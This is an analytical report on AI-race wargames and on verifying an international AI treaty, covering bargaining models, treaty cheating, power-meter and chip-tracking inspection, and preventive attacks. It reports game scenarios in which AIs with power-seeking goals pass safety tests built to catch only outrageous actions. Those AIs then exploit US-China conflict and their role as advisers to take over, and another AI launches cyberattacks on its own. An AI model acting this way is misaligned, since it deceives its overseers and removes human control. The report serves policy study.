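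US officials have also simulated an AI race between the United States and China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that from 2022 his staff ran planning sessions in the White House Situation Room, with officials playing each country. The details remain secret, and Sullivan wouldn't say how the sessions ended.

### A treaty that took six years of game time

In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the teams signed a treaty, and the players afterwards wrote down what each had been trying to do. Two people played the US government, and China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each.

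The US players began with a modest pledge to put all safety research, but no capabilities research, in the public domain. China, which was behind in AI, used its influence to appeal publicly to the United States and Alphabet to share intellectual property and methods in return for its efforts to be a responsible power. It added that it would otherwise have to concentrate on catching up. China had no lead to give up, so it bargained by offering not to join the race in earnest.

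The treaty was called the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where the negotiators met. Washington would keep Alphabet from advancing AI capabilities, Beijing would do the same with Tencent, and safety research would be open to all. A naval clash near Taiwan, in which each side sank a ship, halted the AI negotiations for that turn and almost ended them altogether. China then stepped back, partly because the talks could not continue without peace, so the prospect of an AI deal helped restrain a conflict about something else.

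The teams believed the treaty would freeze the game. Then they learned that companies nobody was playing, such as OpenAI and Sony, were still advancing. Tencent and Alphabet spent influence on pressing these companies to stop, but some carried on. The early agreement also had no arbiter and did not assure the governments that they could oversee the companies.

RAND deliberately built the problem of the outsider into an exercise, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each of three sessions for senior officials, fifteen to twenty participants acted as a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for cyberattacks, and the cabinet had leverage over the model's developer. The second turn introduced an equally capable competitor with few safeguards and freely available model weights,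 and the cabinet lost that leverage. A treaty that binds the leading developers but not a capable outsider has the same weakness, because each signatory gives up its lead without getting the safety it expected in return.

Time pressure can lead to a flawed treaty as well as prevent one. The Singapore drafters finished in a hurry. The US player asked China to post an amended text at once, and the China player left out a line committing China not to hack and to give up a point of cyber power. The US player signed without noticing the omission.

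Unlike the Paris group, this group reached a treaty, though Alphabet later broke it. The group had more time and a team that wanted a treaty from the first turn. But one of the US players later admitted to wanting cooperation because it is cool, not because the game rewarded it. Under the rules, either one side wins or everybody loses. The other players came from an AI safety programme, so the China player expected them to be kind people who would prefer a happy ending. China acted agreeable in public and used the treaty as cover while it secretly built up its cyber power.

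### Plan A and Optimal China

The Singapore game does not show whether a deal depends on who is worried or on who is ahead. Two sessions of the AI Futures exercise come closer to an answer, because the organisers made Washington the worried side in one and Beijing in the other. The account of both sessions is by someone who played in them. The writer followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who was present, and did not disclose their own role.

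In the game known as "Plan A", the worried US government was also much more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It proposed a pause that would last as long as possible. China made a counterproposal but couldn't win support for it even from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause went ahead, and the humans won easily. (*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario for a US-China pause that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, is a written proposal and not a record of this game.)

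In "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent player, and the others played their usual roles. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If each round covered a few months, as in the session Steven Adler described, China would have had three or four rounds.

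China could get ahead of the United States in safety and put all its resources into catching up in compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. But it had nothing to offer a leading country and company that didn't care about the risk of an AI takeover, so it got no pause, and the AIs won easily.

The goals drawn for the AIs in this game made them want power but respect some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for outrageous actions that these AIs would not have taken anyway. The AIs were very persuasive, though not superhumanly so. Past a certain level of capability, everyone who mattered needed AI advisers. The AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their goals, so an unresolved quarrel between Washington and Beijing gave them an opening.

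Leverage also shifted during play. Conventional missile strikes destroyed much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan, the largest producer of new chips, more important. If the world owned as much compute as Taiwan makes in 50 months, one month of production would add 2%. If strikes then destroyed four fifths of that stock, a month of production would add 10%, and whoever controlled Taiwan's exports would have five times the influence on who leads. Terms based on the balance of compute at signing may therefore look wrong to one party a month later.

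Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed that China's situation was rough but thought its player had been too cautious. He would like to rerun the game to see whether China can win by pressing harder for a deal early.

All of this comes from one player's account of two games, and the games differed in more than which government was alarmed. The organisers also made that government unusually competent, which may partly explain the outcome. The AIs' goals were drawn at random, and a luckier draw in Optimal China might have saved the humans without a treaty. But the account includes an explanation that doesn't depend on luck, which is that the United States could get a pause because of what each side expected to happen if the talks failed.

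### The bargaining range

A party's fallback is what it expects to get without an agreement. Negotiators call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. A government accepts a deal only if it beats the fallback, so the possible deals lie between the least one side will take and the most the other will give. If the first amount is larger than the second, no deal is possible.

The account of the two games gives no figures, but a small calculation with invented ones shows how the fallbacks could produce both results. Let control over everything advanced AI makes possible be worth 100. If the two countries race and humans stay in charge, the United States wins the 100 with probability *w*, and China wins it otherwise. If the AIs take over, both get nothing. The US government puts the risk of that at *a* and the Chinese government puts it at *b*. For simplicity, a pause removes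 the risk completely but costs the United States *c* in delayed benefits. The fallbacks are then:

- United States: 100 × *w* × (1 − *a*)
- China: 100 × (1 − *w*) × (1 − *b*)

A deal gives China a share *s* and leaves the United States with 100 − *s* − *c*. The last column of the table shows what would happen in Optimal China if China had time to narrow the compute gap. The cost of delay is 5 in all three columns.

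| | Plan A | Optimal China | Optimal China, smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US wins the race (*w*) | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Takeover risk as the US sees it (*a*) | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Takeover risk as China sees it (*b*) | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| US fallback | 54 | 90 | 70 |
| Chinese fallback, the least China accepts | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| The most the US concedes | 41 | 5 | 25 |
| Range for China's share | 9 to 41 | none | 18 to 25 |

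In Plan A, the Americans expect to win a race but fear the result, so they can concede a lot. China expects to lose and will settle for 9. The player had a similar impression, that China would have accepted nearly any deal that gave it some share of the future. In Optimal China, the Americans see no danger and would concede no more than 5, but even a frightened China needs 6.

With a little algebra, the condition for any deal to exist becomes:

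*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b* ≥ *c* / 100

Each government's fear of a takeover counts in proportion to its chance of winning. If the United States sees a 40% risk, that adds 36 percentage points to the left-hand side, while the same risk seen by China adds 4. The likely loser's fear does little to widen the range, because it expected to get little even without a takeover.

The last column fits both China's strategy in the game and Kokotajlo's reply. China was right to try to narrow the compute gap, since a better chance of winning would have opened a bargaining range even if the United States was unworried. But nine months was probably too short to build the data centres. By pressing for a deal at once, China could at least have kept an offer open in every round. In this model, that would have helped only if the Americans changed their minds about the danger or about their chances of winning.

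China's view that American dominance was unacceptable gives it no leverage, because dominance is also the most likely result of refusing a deal. A refusal gives leverage only if it hurts the other side. If China could credibly threaten to reduce the American fallback from 90 to 80, the United States would concede up to 15, creating a range of deals both sides would accept. But the United States might retaliate instead.

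Allies can change a side's chance of winning, for instance by supplying chips, and can affect where the two sides settle within the range of deals both would accept. In Plan A, Brazil's refusal to back the counterproposal probably worsened the terms for China, but it didn't make a deal impossible.

The leader also has an advantage that the calculation leaves out, because its own pause may slow its rival. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that Chinese AI progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. If so, an American government that stops first loses less of its lead than it seems to, since China would slow somewhat even without choosing to, while a Chinese government that stops first would not slow the United States in the same way.

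The model also assumes that China will receive its share. The United States could build the decisive system and then keep everything, so China should value a promise of 20 at only the amount it expects to get. The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, although Optimal China had both an unworried US government and a leading company that didn't want to stop.

### What American players want when China or an AI threatens

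RAND's exercises have no Chinese team and so no bargaining, but they provide evidence on what changes *a* and *w*, the American estimates of the danger and of the chance of winning. RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In it, China has a crash programme and an American company believes it has reached AGI. If each group was the series' usual size of ten to sixteen people, there were 60 to 96 players in total.

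Predd and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI. Their advice also depended on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage, a lasting lead for whoever reaches AGI first. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require shortcuts around the government's normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

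Someone who believes in first-mover advantage thinks that a race has a large prize and that a pause might forfeit it, so they need to be very alarmed before any deal looks attractive. Lack of time made a deal even harder to reach, because Washington can begin speeding up alone, but a deal requires an answer from Beijing. This evidence, from a quite different kind of exercise, supports the facilitators' impression that endgame talks fail.

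The players were also unsure whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's system was what the company claimed. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gives a lasting lead. Evidence that the lead would be short-lived could help a deal by making winning less valuable, but evidence that it would last could hurt one by giving those who already believe in it a reason to hurry.

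In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players' view of China depended on whom they blamed. Fifty people played it in four runs: seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts. In the first turn, when nobody yet knew who was behind the cyberattack, the players favoured incompatible responses, as Smith and colleagues report:

- If China had done it, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
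- If terrorists had done it, Washington should build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI had done it on its own, Washington needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread.

A government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask it for close cooperation in the same week. Some players looked for measures that would be right in any case, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised.

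Once the players learned in the second turn that an AI was responsible, all four groups said cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. They wished they already had a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, because they doubted diplomats could set one up in time. They also asked for ways to deter China and others from exploiting the emergency. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the world's telecommunications, so even a government willing to cooperate might not know whether a message from the other side was genuine.

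The exercise makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality because RAND tells the players what caused the emergency, and they believe it. A real president might have to act on a disputed analysis and then persuade Beijing that the AI was not an American weapon. The cooperation the players wanted was also narrower than an agreement on AI development, since two governments can isolate infected networks together and resume their AI race when the emergency is over. Still, the four groups show that the same officials can want to confront China or work with it depending on what caused the emergency, which they may not know.

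### Whether a warning shot produces a deal

Several exercises include an accident or an early warning, which many people hope would frighten governments into an agreement. The published accounts of these exercises describe few, if any, deals that resulted from such an event.

In a simulation at a Georgia Tech workshop, players received a preliminary World Health Organization report that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China was the most alarmed and found it quicker to act alone than to ask for help. That player quickly closed the borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability around the world, and some players took advantage of the chaos. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, said of China's move, "There's just no way I could have predicted that response."

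Shenk and colleagues ran RAND's Viral Uplift scenario in ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercises had no Chinese team, so they can't show whether a shared accident would lead two governments to negotiate.

Shared alarm came closest to producing a deal in the Singapore game, after the treaty had failed. Alphabet's open attempt at human-level AI shocked the other players, and China gathered much of the world into a coalition for peaceful AI. The American team wanted to join, but the facilitator gave the move a very low chance of success because the country had a populist president at the time, and the dice roll failed. The coalition therefore did not include the United States, which was Alphabet's home country and had the leading AI project.

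A warning shot may therefore divide governments if it has an obvious culprit, or if each government can protect itself fastest by acting alone. It seems most likely to help them agree when nobody is to blame and no government can cope alone, as in the second turn of Robot Insurgency. Even there, players wanted channels they should have set up earlier.

### Alarm, a leader's offer and enough time

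Three conditions recur in this evidence: the sides believe in the danger, the leader is willing to propose a deal, and the sides have enough time to conclude it. Four of the games had players on both sides and a clear result.

| Game | Who was alarmed | Who pushed for a deal | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | US government | United States | Not reported, probably under a year | Pause |
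| Optimal China | Chinese government | China | About nine months | No pause |
| Singapore game | Mainly the US team | United States, with China bargaining | About six years | Treaty, later broken |
| Paris game | The moderator | Nobody among the players | About a year | No deal |

Players can reach an agreement without all of them believing in the danger. In Plan A, only the American government, which expected to win the race, needed to be afraid. China had reason to agree without sharing that fear, because a modest share of a safe future was better than losing a race. Information alone is not enough to produce alarm or action. In Paris, the moderator told all the teams about the danger and none of them acted on it. Shared alarm may matter more once a treaty is in force, because a party that never believed in the danger has less reason to comply.

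All four games are consistent with the idea that a deal depends on the leader's willingness to propose one. The US sponsored a deal in the two games that reached one, and in neither of the others. But in Plan A and the Singapore game, the American side proposed a deal because it was worried about AI or simply liked cooperation, so we can't separate the effect of the offer from the effect of the attitude behind it. None of the games included a leader who proposed a pause for another reason, such as fear of a war over Taiwan.

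Of the conditions for reaching an agreement, having enough time has the most support in Intelligence Rising and the least in the AI Futures games. The AI Futures exercise normally keeps to a fixed timetable, so Plan A probably began about as late as Optimal China. If so, the United States got a pause in Plan A in roughly the same few months in which China made no progress in Optimal China. A strong and determined leader may need little time, because the other sides have poor alternatives to a deal and sign quickly. A follower needs time to improve its own chances or change the leader's mind. Two closely matched sides also need time, since each can hold out for better terms.

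Kokotajlo's proposed rerun would be a useful test of this. If China pressed for a deal from the first round and still failed against an unworried United States, lack of time would be a poor explanation for its failure in the original game. A better test would start the same game two or three years earlier without changing the players' outlooks.

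## Secret cheating and verification

In the Singapore game, Alphabet broke the treaty openly. The facilitator also gives every party the chance to cheat in secret.

### The defection check

After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator privately asks each one whether it will comply. Cheating is harder when the teams have put more effort into verification, meaning the inspections, monitoring and technical measures they use to check on one another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that at least one team with large research resources usually defects, but their 43 games produced few treaties, so "usually" may describe only a handful of cases.

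The result doesn't mean that most teams cheat. If each of four teams had a 20% chance of cheating and decided independently, at least one would cheat in 59% of games. With ten parties, a 7% chance each would make a breach more likely than not. The risk would also grow with the number of parties in a real agreement that had to bind several companies as well as two governments.

The facilitator's question may prompt some of the cheating. Players who hadn't thought of cheating learn from the question that the game has rules for it, and they may suspect that the facilitator is hoping for drama. But dropping the question might not make the game more realistic, because real governments employ people to propose secret programmes, while two or three players running a superpower for an afternoon may be too busy to think of one.

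A fairer test would record what teams do instead of asking what they intend. Teams already allocate their research capacity in secret, so the facilitator could note which of them exceed the treaty's limit. To measure the effect of the question, a researcher could ask it in a randomly chosen half of the games and compare the number of breaches. The strength of inspections could be varied in the same way. Every game would have to start with a signed treaty, because so few groups reach one. If 80% of the groups that heard the question broke the treaty and 50% of the others did, the researcher would need about 39 groups of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 78 games, compared with the 43 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected in almost four years.

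### How players cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to sign a limit and secretly continue the restricted work, as the Microsoft players did. A team that already has researchers and computers needs nothing else. Teams also bribe a rival's staff and steal research secrets or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Theft suits a team that is behind, because one success can replace years of research.

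Theft can also undo an agreement that everyone is otherwise keeping. A cap on training stops the leader from pulling further ahead, but it doesn't protect the model the leader already has. A rival that copies the weights gets that model without a forbidden training run, so it can catch up overnight even if every data centre passes inspection.

The invented figures for Plan A show how theft can change the terms of a deal. The United States had a 90% chance of winning a race, and China would accept any share above 9 out of 100. If China stole the leading American model and the chances became even, racing would be worth 45 to China, so a treaty that promised it 20 would no longer be a good deal. The two sides could still agree on a share between 45 and 65, but the Americans would have to make a much larger concession to the country that had just stolen their model.

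Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players rarely give priority to audits, and the rules may explain why. An inspection uses up one team's policy action and produces nothing that team can show off, while all the parties share the benefit. Teams that plan to cheat prefer weak inspections, and teams that trust the others see no need to inspect them. The games therefore mostly show what happens to treaties that hardly anyone checks. Evidence on whether serious inspections would make a treaty hold has to come from theory and engineering.

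### How likely detection has to be

With payoffs of 5 for cheating while others comply (T), 3 for mutual compliance (R) and 1 for mutual defection (P), an 11% chance per year of being caught cheating is enough to keep a patient state compliant. This result assumes that it is never too late to respond to the cheating.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops this assumption. Two countries pause AI development, and one of them may secretly resume. The other then has a limited time, called the response window, to notice and restart its own programme before the cheat overtakes it. If it notices in time, both countries race and get P. If it doesn't, the cheat gets T. A state therefore complies if the probability of detection within the window is at least

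(T − R) / (T − P)

The required probability is 50% in the example, and 90% if the payoff from racing alone rises to 21. Gan's illustrative payoffs give about 32%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which the required probability is the gain from successful cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty for getting caught. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker inspections. In the example, sanctions that reduced a caught cheat's payoff by another 2 would lower the required probability from 50% to 33%.

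Gan's 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a rational government, but a government that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, more than either country in the model would pay for.

The response window also shrinks. Gan's follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. But the follower's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. One started after a year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one started after two years would need 5.7. Unless inspectors stepped up their work, their chance of catching a cheat in time would fall from 32% at the start to 24% after a year and 17% after two. In the main example, the extra work costs more than the treaty is worth from about month 19. The treaty would last until about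 month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but only until month 11 if the leader needed two months to restart.

The payoffs and monitoring costs are made up, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is more reliable. In the model, the window stays open if the treaty also stops the follower's research capacity from growing, for instance by freezing its stock of chips.

### Watching declared data centres

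*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: checking that known chips follow the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. The first is the easiest because inspectors know where to look. They mainly have to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one. Most proposals allow the latter, which is called inference.

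Electricity use can reveal whether a data centre is training AI. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre with a meter its operator couldn't tamper with. From five minutes of readings, their method recognised at least 96% of training runs the operator didn't try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

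They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that defeated the method was to vary the work in each cycle so much that the rhythm disappeared. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, hiding also required 93% to 267% more compute to get equally good results.

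A detection rate of 87% is well above the 32% or 50% that the deterrence calculation requires. False alarms are a bigger worry. At the rate of 0.1% that Kimpson and colleagues used for a full run, inspectors who tested 100 honest data centres every day would get about three dozen false alarms a year. Inspectors should therefore visit the site after an alarm, before any country responds by racing. The meter also reacts to any other work with a similar rhythm, and nobody has tried the method on a real data centre with many chips.

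Measurements taken closer to the chip reveal more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from a real Nvidia H200 chip, including some of training hidden inside declared inference. Other researchers use the chips' own readings of power and memory use. Kimpson and colleagues report that one such system identified training with 98% accuracy, but with only 43% to 87% accuracy when an operator disguised the hardest cases. The system also requires inspectors to trust readings from hardware that the suspect controls.

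Inspectors can also pick a declared computation and repeat it. Repeated AI calculations often give slightly different results, and a cheat could hide information in the differences. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of recent papers by its staff reports that Naci Cankaya has shown an auditor can reproduce an existing model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware, if the auditor knows the details of the original setup. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.) Inspectors can expose false declarations this way, but not computations that nobody declared.

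A declared building may also contain undeclared chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest verifying the design of data centres, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do for nuclear facilities. These checks could reveal hidden rooms.

### Tracking chips and finding hidden sites

New AI chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the special memory they need. Inspectors at these companies could register every chip and follow it to a monitored data centre, but they would miss chips sold before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten use data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to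 an owner. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Parshall estimates that 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. That much computation is ten times the highest threshold in any current regulation.

Satellites can find large hidden data centres without the other country's permission. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous training runs need fewer chips, detecting hidden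 sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. They can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tries seriously to conceal them.

A cheat can also split one training run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. Parshall investigated whether their power use would reveal such sites on the American electricity grid. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that one draft treaty would leave unregistered, use about as much power as 20 homes, day and night. Most businesses close in the evening, so a site drawing constant power through its own meter would stand out. A cheat would therefore put the chips behind the meter of a larger customer. Parshall assumes that this customer must use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States.

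The table gives the number of random inspections per year needed to find at least one of the hidden sites within two years with 95% probability. It assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

| Size of training run (operations) | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Bigger training runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors only have to find one. For comparison, the US agency for workplace safety carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. By Parshall's method, a run of that size would fit in two 16-chip sites, and inspectors would have to visit more than three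 quarters of all possible hosts. Random visits can't enforce such a low limit, so enforcement would depend on tracking the chips.

Parshall's method also needs honest data from the power companies. The US government could use it to catch an American company cheating, but the Chinese government would have to trust what the US reported. The method works between governments only if each lets the other read its country's power meters.

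A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect 87% of illicit runs in declared data centres but only 10% of those at hidden sites, the probability that matters for deterrence is 10%.

### Whistleblowers and research that needs few chips

People can reveal cheating that satellites and meters miss. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 sites would keep one or two people busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something odd. If 50 people know enough to be suspicious, and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting their suspicions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so within two years. That is enough to deter cheating in the examples above.

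A government can lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families, and its opponent may not believe a lone defector. Still, MIRI considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest first steps because it requires no new technology.

Whistleblowers matter even more for limits on research, because a few people with modest computing power may discover a better training method, and satellite images wouldn't reveal their work. Such discoveries also weaken every limit on training, because developers then need fewer operations to train a model with the same ability. In Parshall's calculations, training efficiency currently improves by a factor of three per year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and the number of inspections needed to catch a hidden run will rise from about 2,600 to 24,000 a year. If restrictions on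 research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 per year, the same change would take almost six years.

According to MIRI's summary, a paper by Aaron Scher examines more than 20 ways to verify limits on research, including international search warrants and reviews of the code that companies use for training. Software could do most of the reviewing and pass only suspicious cases to a person, so fewer people would see a company's secrets. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also relies on interviews with researchers. These methods can catch an organised research programme, but probably not an idea that two colleagues keep to themselves until the treaty ends.

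In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that reasoning models can gain abilities without further training by doing more computation when they answer a question. A limit on training would not prevent this, so Daley regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now and expects that inspectors will later have to monitor other things.

### Tests against people who hide

No published exercise seems to have had one team hide an AI project while another looked for it. In the engineering studies, the researchers who built the detector usually also chose the disguises it was tested against, and someone actually cheating might find a more effective one.

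The closest thing to a realistic test of detection comes from illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much power as 16 AI chips. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity flowing into each part of the grid with the amount on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This is encouraging because the growers had every reason to hide, but the method detects only stolen electricity, so it would miss an AI developer who pays the bill. The growers also had no government helping them.

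Daley wants companies, agencies and independent scientists to test verification systems before governments commit to positions. They would agree on what a cheater could do, attack the systems, and publish how often the attacks succeed, but not how they work. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

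### Inspection exposes secrets

Governments may refuse inspections even when they would work. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the visits also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Measurement could not have settled whether three or seven inspections were enough, because that depended on how much uncertainty each government would accept.

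Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. It is especially severe for AI because one data centre may serve customers, researchers and the military. Records of its power use and breakdowns could show a rival how often a company runs experiments and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying releases less data, so its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

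In 58 of 61 past verification arrangements between two states, the parties did the checking themselves, according to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*. AMC Insights (2026) describes how thirty Americans lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides could check what came out without learning everything that went on inside.

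Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something similar for data. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* explains a version called the "Glass Perimeter", which works roughly like this:

1. Every cable into or out of the data centre passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, so that the inspecting country gets a copy of the signal without touching the owner's computers.
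2. The inspectors' computer, which stays on site, turns the outgoing data into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the data changes but doesn't reveal the contents. Only the hashes leave the building, and the owner can check each one.
3. The inspectors later choose some outputs to audit. The owner sends the model and the original input to computers in a sealed room, which repeat the calculation and compare the hashes.
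4. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

The number of audits inspectors need depends on how much cheating they want to rule out, not on the size of the data centre. If *n* random audits find no violation, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 3/*n* of the traffic breaks the rules. With 300 clean audits, they can be 95% confident that this share is below 1%.

The components of this system exist, but engineers have not yet combined them in a way that is affordable and hard to tamper with. The system is also better suited to inference than to training, because auditors can reproduce the answer to each question. Training can run for a long time before it saves a result, and repeating that stretch might take the entire data centre. Spreading training over many small sites makes cheating easier to hide, but it might also make honest training easier to verify, because auditors could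 repeat the work of one site at a time.

Another approach is to build the checks into the chips, so that a company can prove what it ran without revealing the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this technology is suitable for tasks on a single chip but can't yet certify a whole frontier training run. The approach also requires both countries to trust the same chip, whereas the Glass Perimeter lets each use its own.

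Cryptography cannot conceal a data centre's location. Inspectors have to know the location and how much power the data centre needs, and a rival could use the same information to choose what to bomb.

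## Why the side that is behind attacks, and what might prevent it

A government has the most reason to destroy a rival's data centre when it believes that the AI inside will soon end the government's independence. In Intelligence Rising, players who have fallen behind tend to come to believe this in the last turns, and then they attack.

### Attacks in the last turns

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a sequence that recurs in their games. When one bloc is about to deploy radically transformative AI, the team or bloc close behind expects the leader to dominate it permanently and has no time left to catch up. It therefore launches a cyber or military attack to stop the deployment, even if the leader has worked hard on safety.

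Under the rules, a team that is behind has good reasons to build up cyber power before military power. Cyber power lets it secretly spy on the leader, steal its research, sabotage its computers and protect its own. Military force can destroy a data centre, but it can't keep hackers out of a laboratory, and hostile moves between the United States and China lower global stability. In the Singapore game, China built up cyber power first.

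Players also try to disrupt the leader's supply of chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report moves against Taiwan in "around a third of the most recent games", an estimate from memory. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it and make the world less stable. A blockade may therefore gain the side that is behind a little time but cause a crisis that makes negotiation harder, as the naval clash near Taiwan did in the Singapore game.

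A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then spread to data centres. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that either side might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions.

### Why safety work does not reassure a rival

The side that is behind fears both that its rival will lose control of a very powerful AI and that it will keep control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues in a passage Mazarr quotes that other states may not survive in either case. A rival that keeps control can do what it likes to them. Safety work reduces only the danger from loss of control.

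Reducing the risk of an AI takeover can even increase the risk of American dominance. In the invented figures for Optimal China, the United States wins the race 90% of the time if humans stay in charge. With a 40% risk of an AI takeover, China faces a 54% chance of American dominance and has a 6% chance of winning. If American engineers remove the takeover risk completely, the chance of dominance rises to 90% and China's chance of winning rises only to 10%, so a Chinese government that considers dominance as bad as extinction would see little improvement.

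A leader who expects an attack has a reason to deploy sooner, before the runner-up is ready. That leaves less time for safety work and for the runner-up to consider alternatives to attacking.

### Would a real government attack?

Mueller argues that an AI race leads to war only if leaders acquire a motive for using force and then decide that force is worth the risk. Games are better at creating the motive than at representing the decision. In Intelligence Rising, a war on the last turn has few consequences for the players who start it, because the game is nearly over. If the rules also count second place as a loss, the runner-up has little to lose by attacking, whereas a real government that came second would still have a country to govern.

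China might not want to attack. Mueller considers a possible "fast follower" strategy, in which China would let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and put them to better use. Sabotaging American research would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. According to Mazarr, most reports indicate that Chinese experts expect gradual competition with no sudden defeat, and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single decisive threshold became apparent.

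The leading state may be more dangerous than the one behind. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its position to get worse, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that such a war is unlikely overall, but more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state with AGI might have both better weapons and a lead to protect. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the games draw attention to the less likely attacker, and an agreement has to restrain the leading state at least as much as the one behind.

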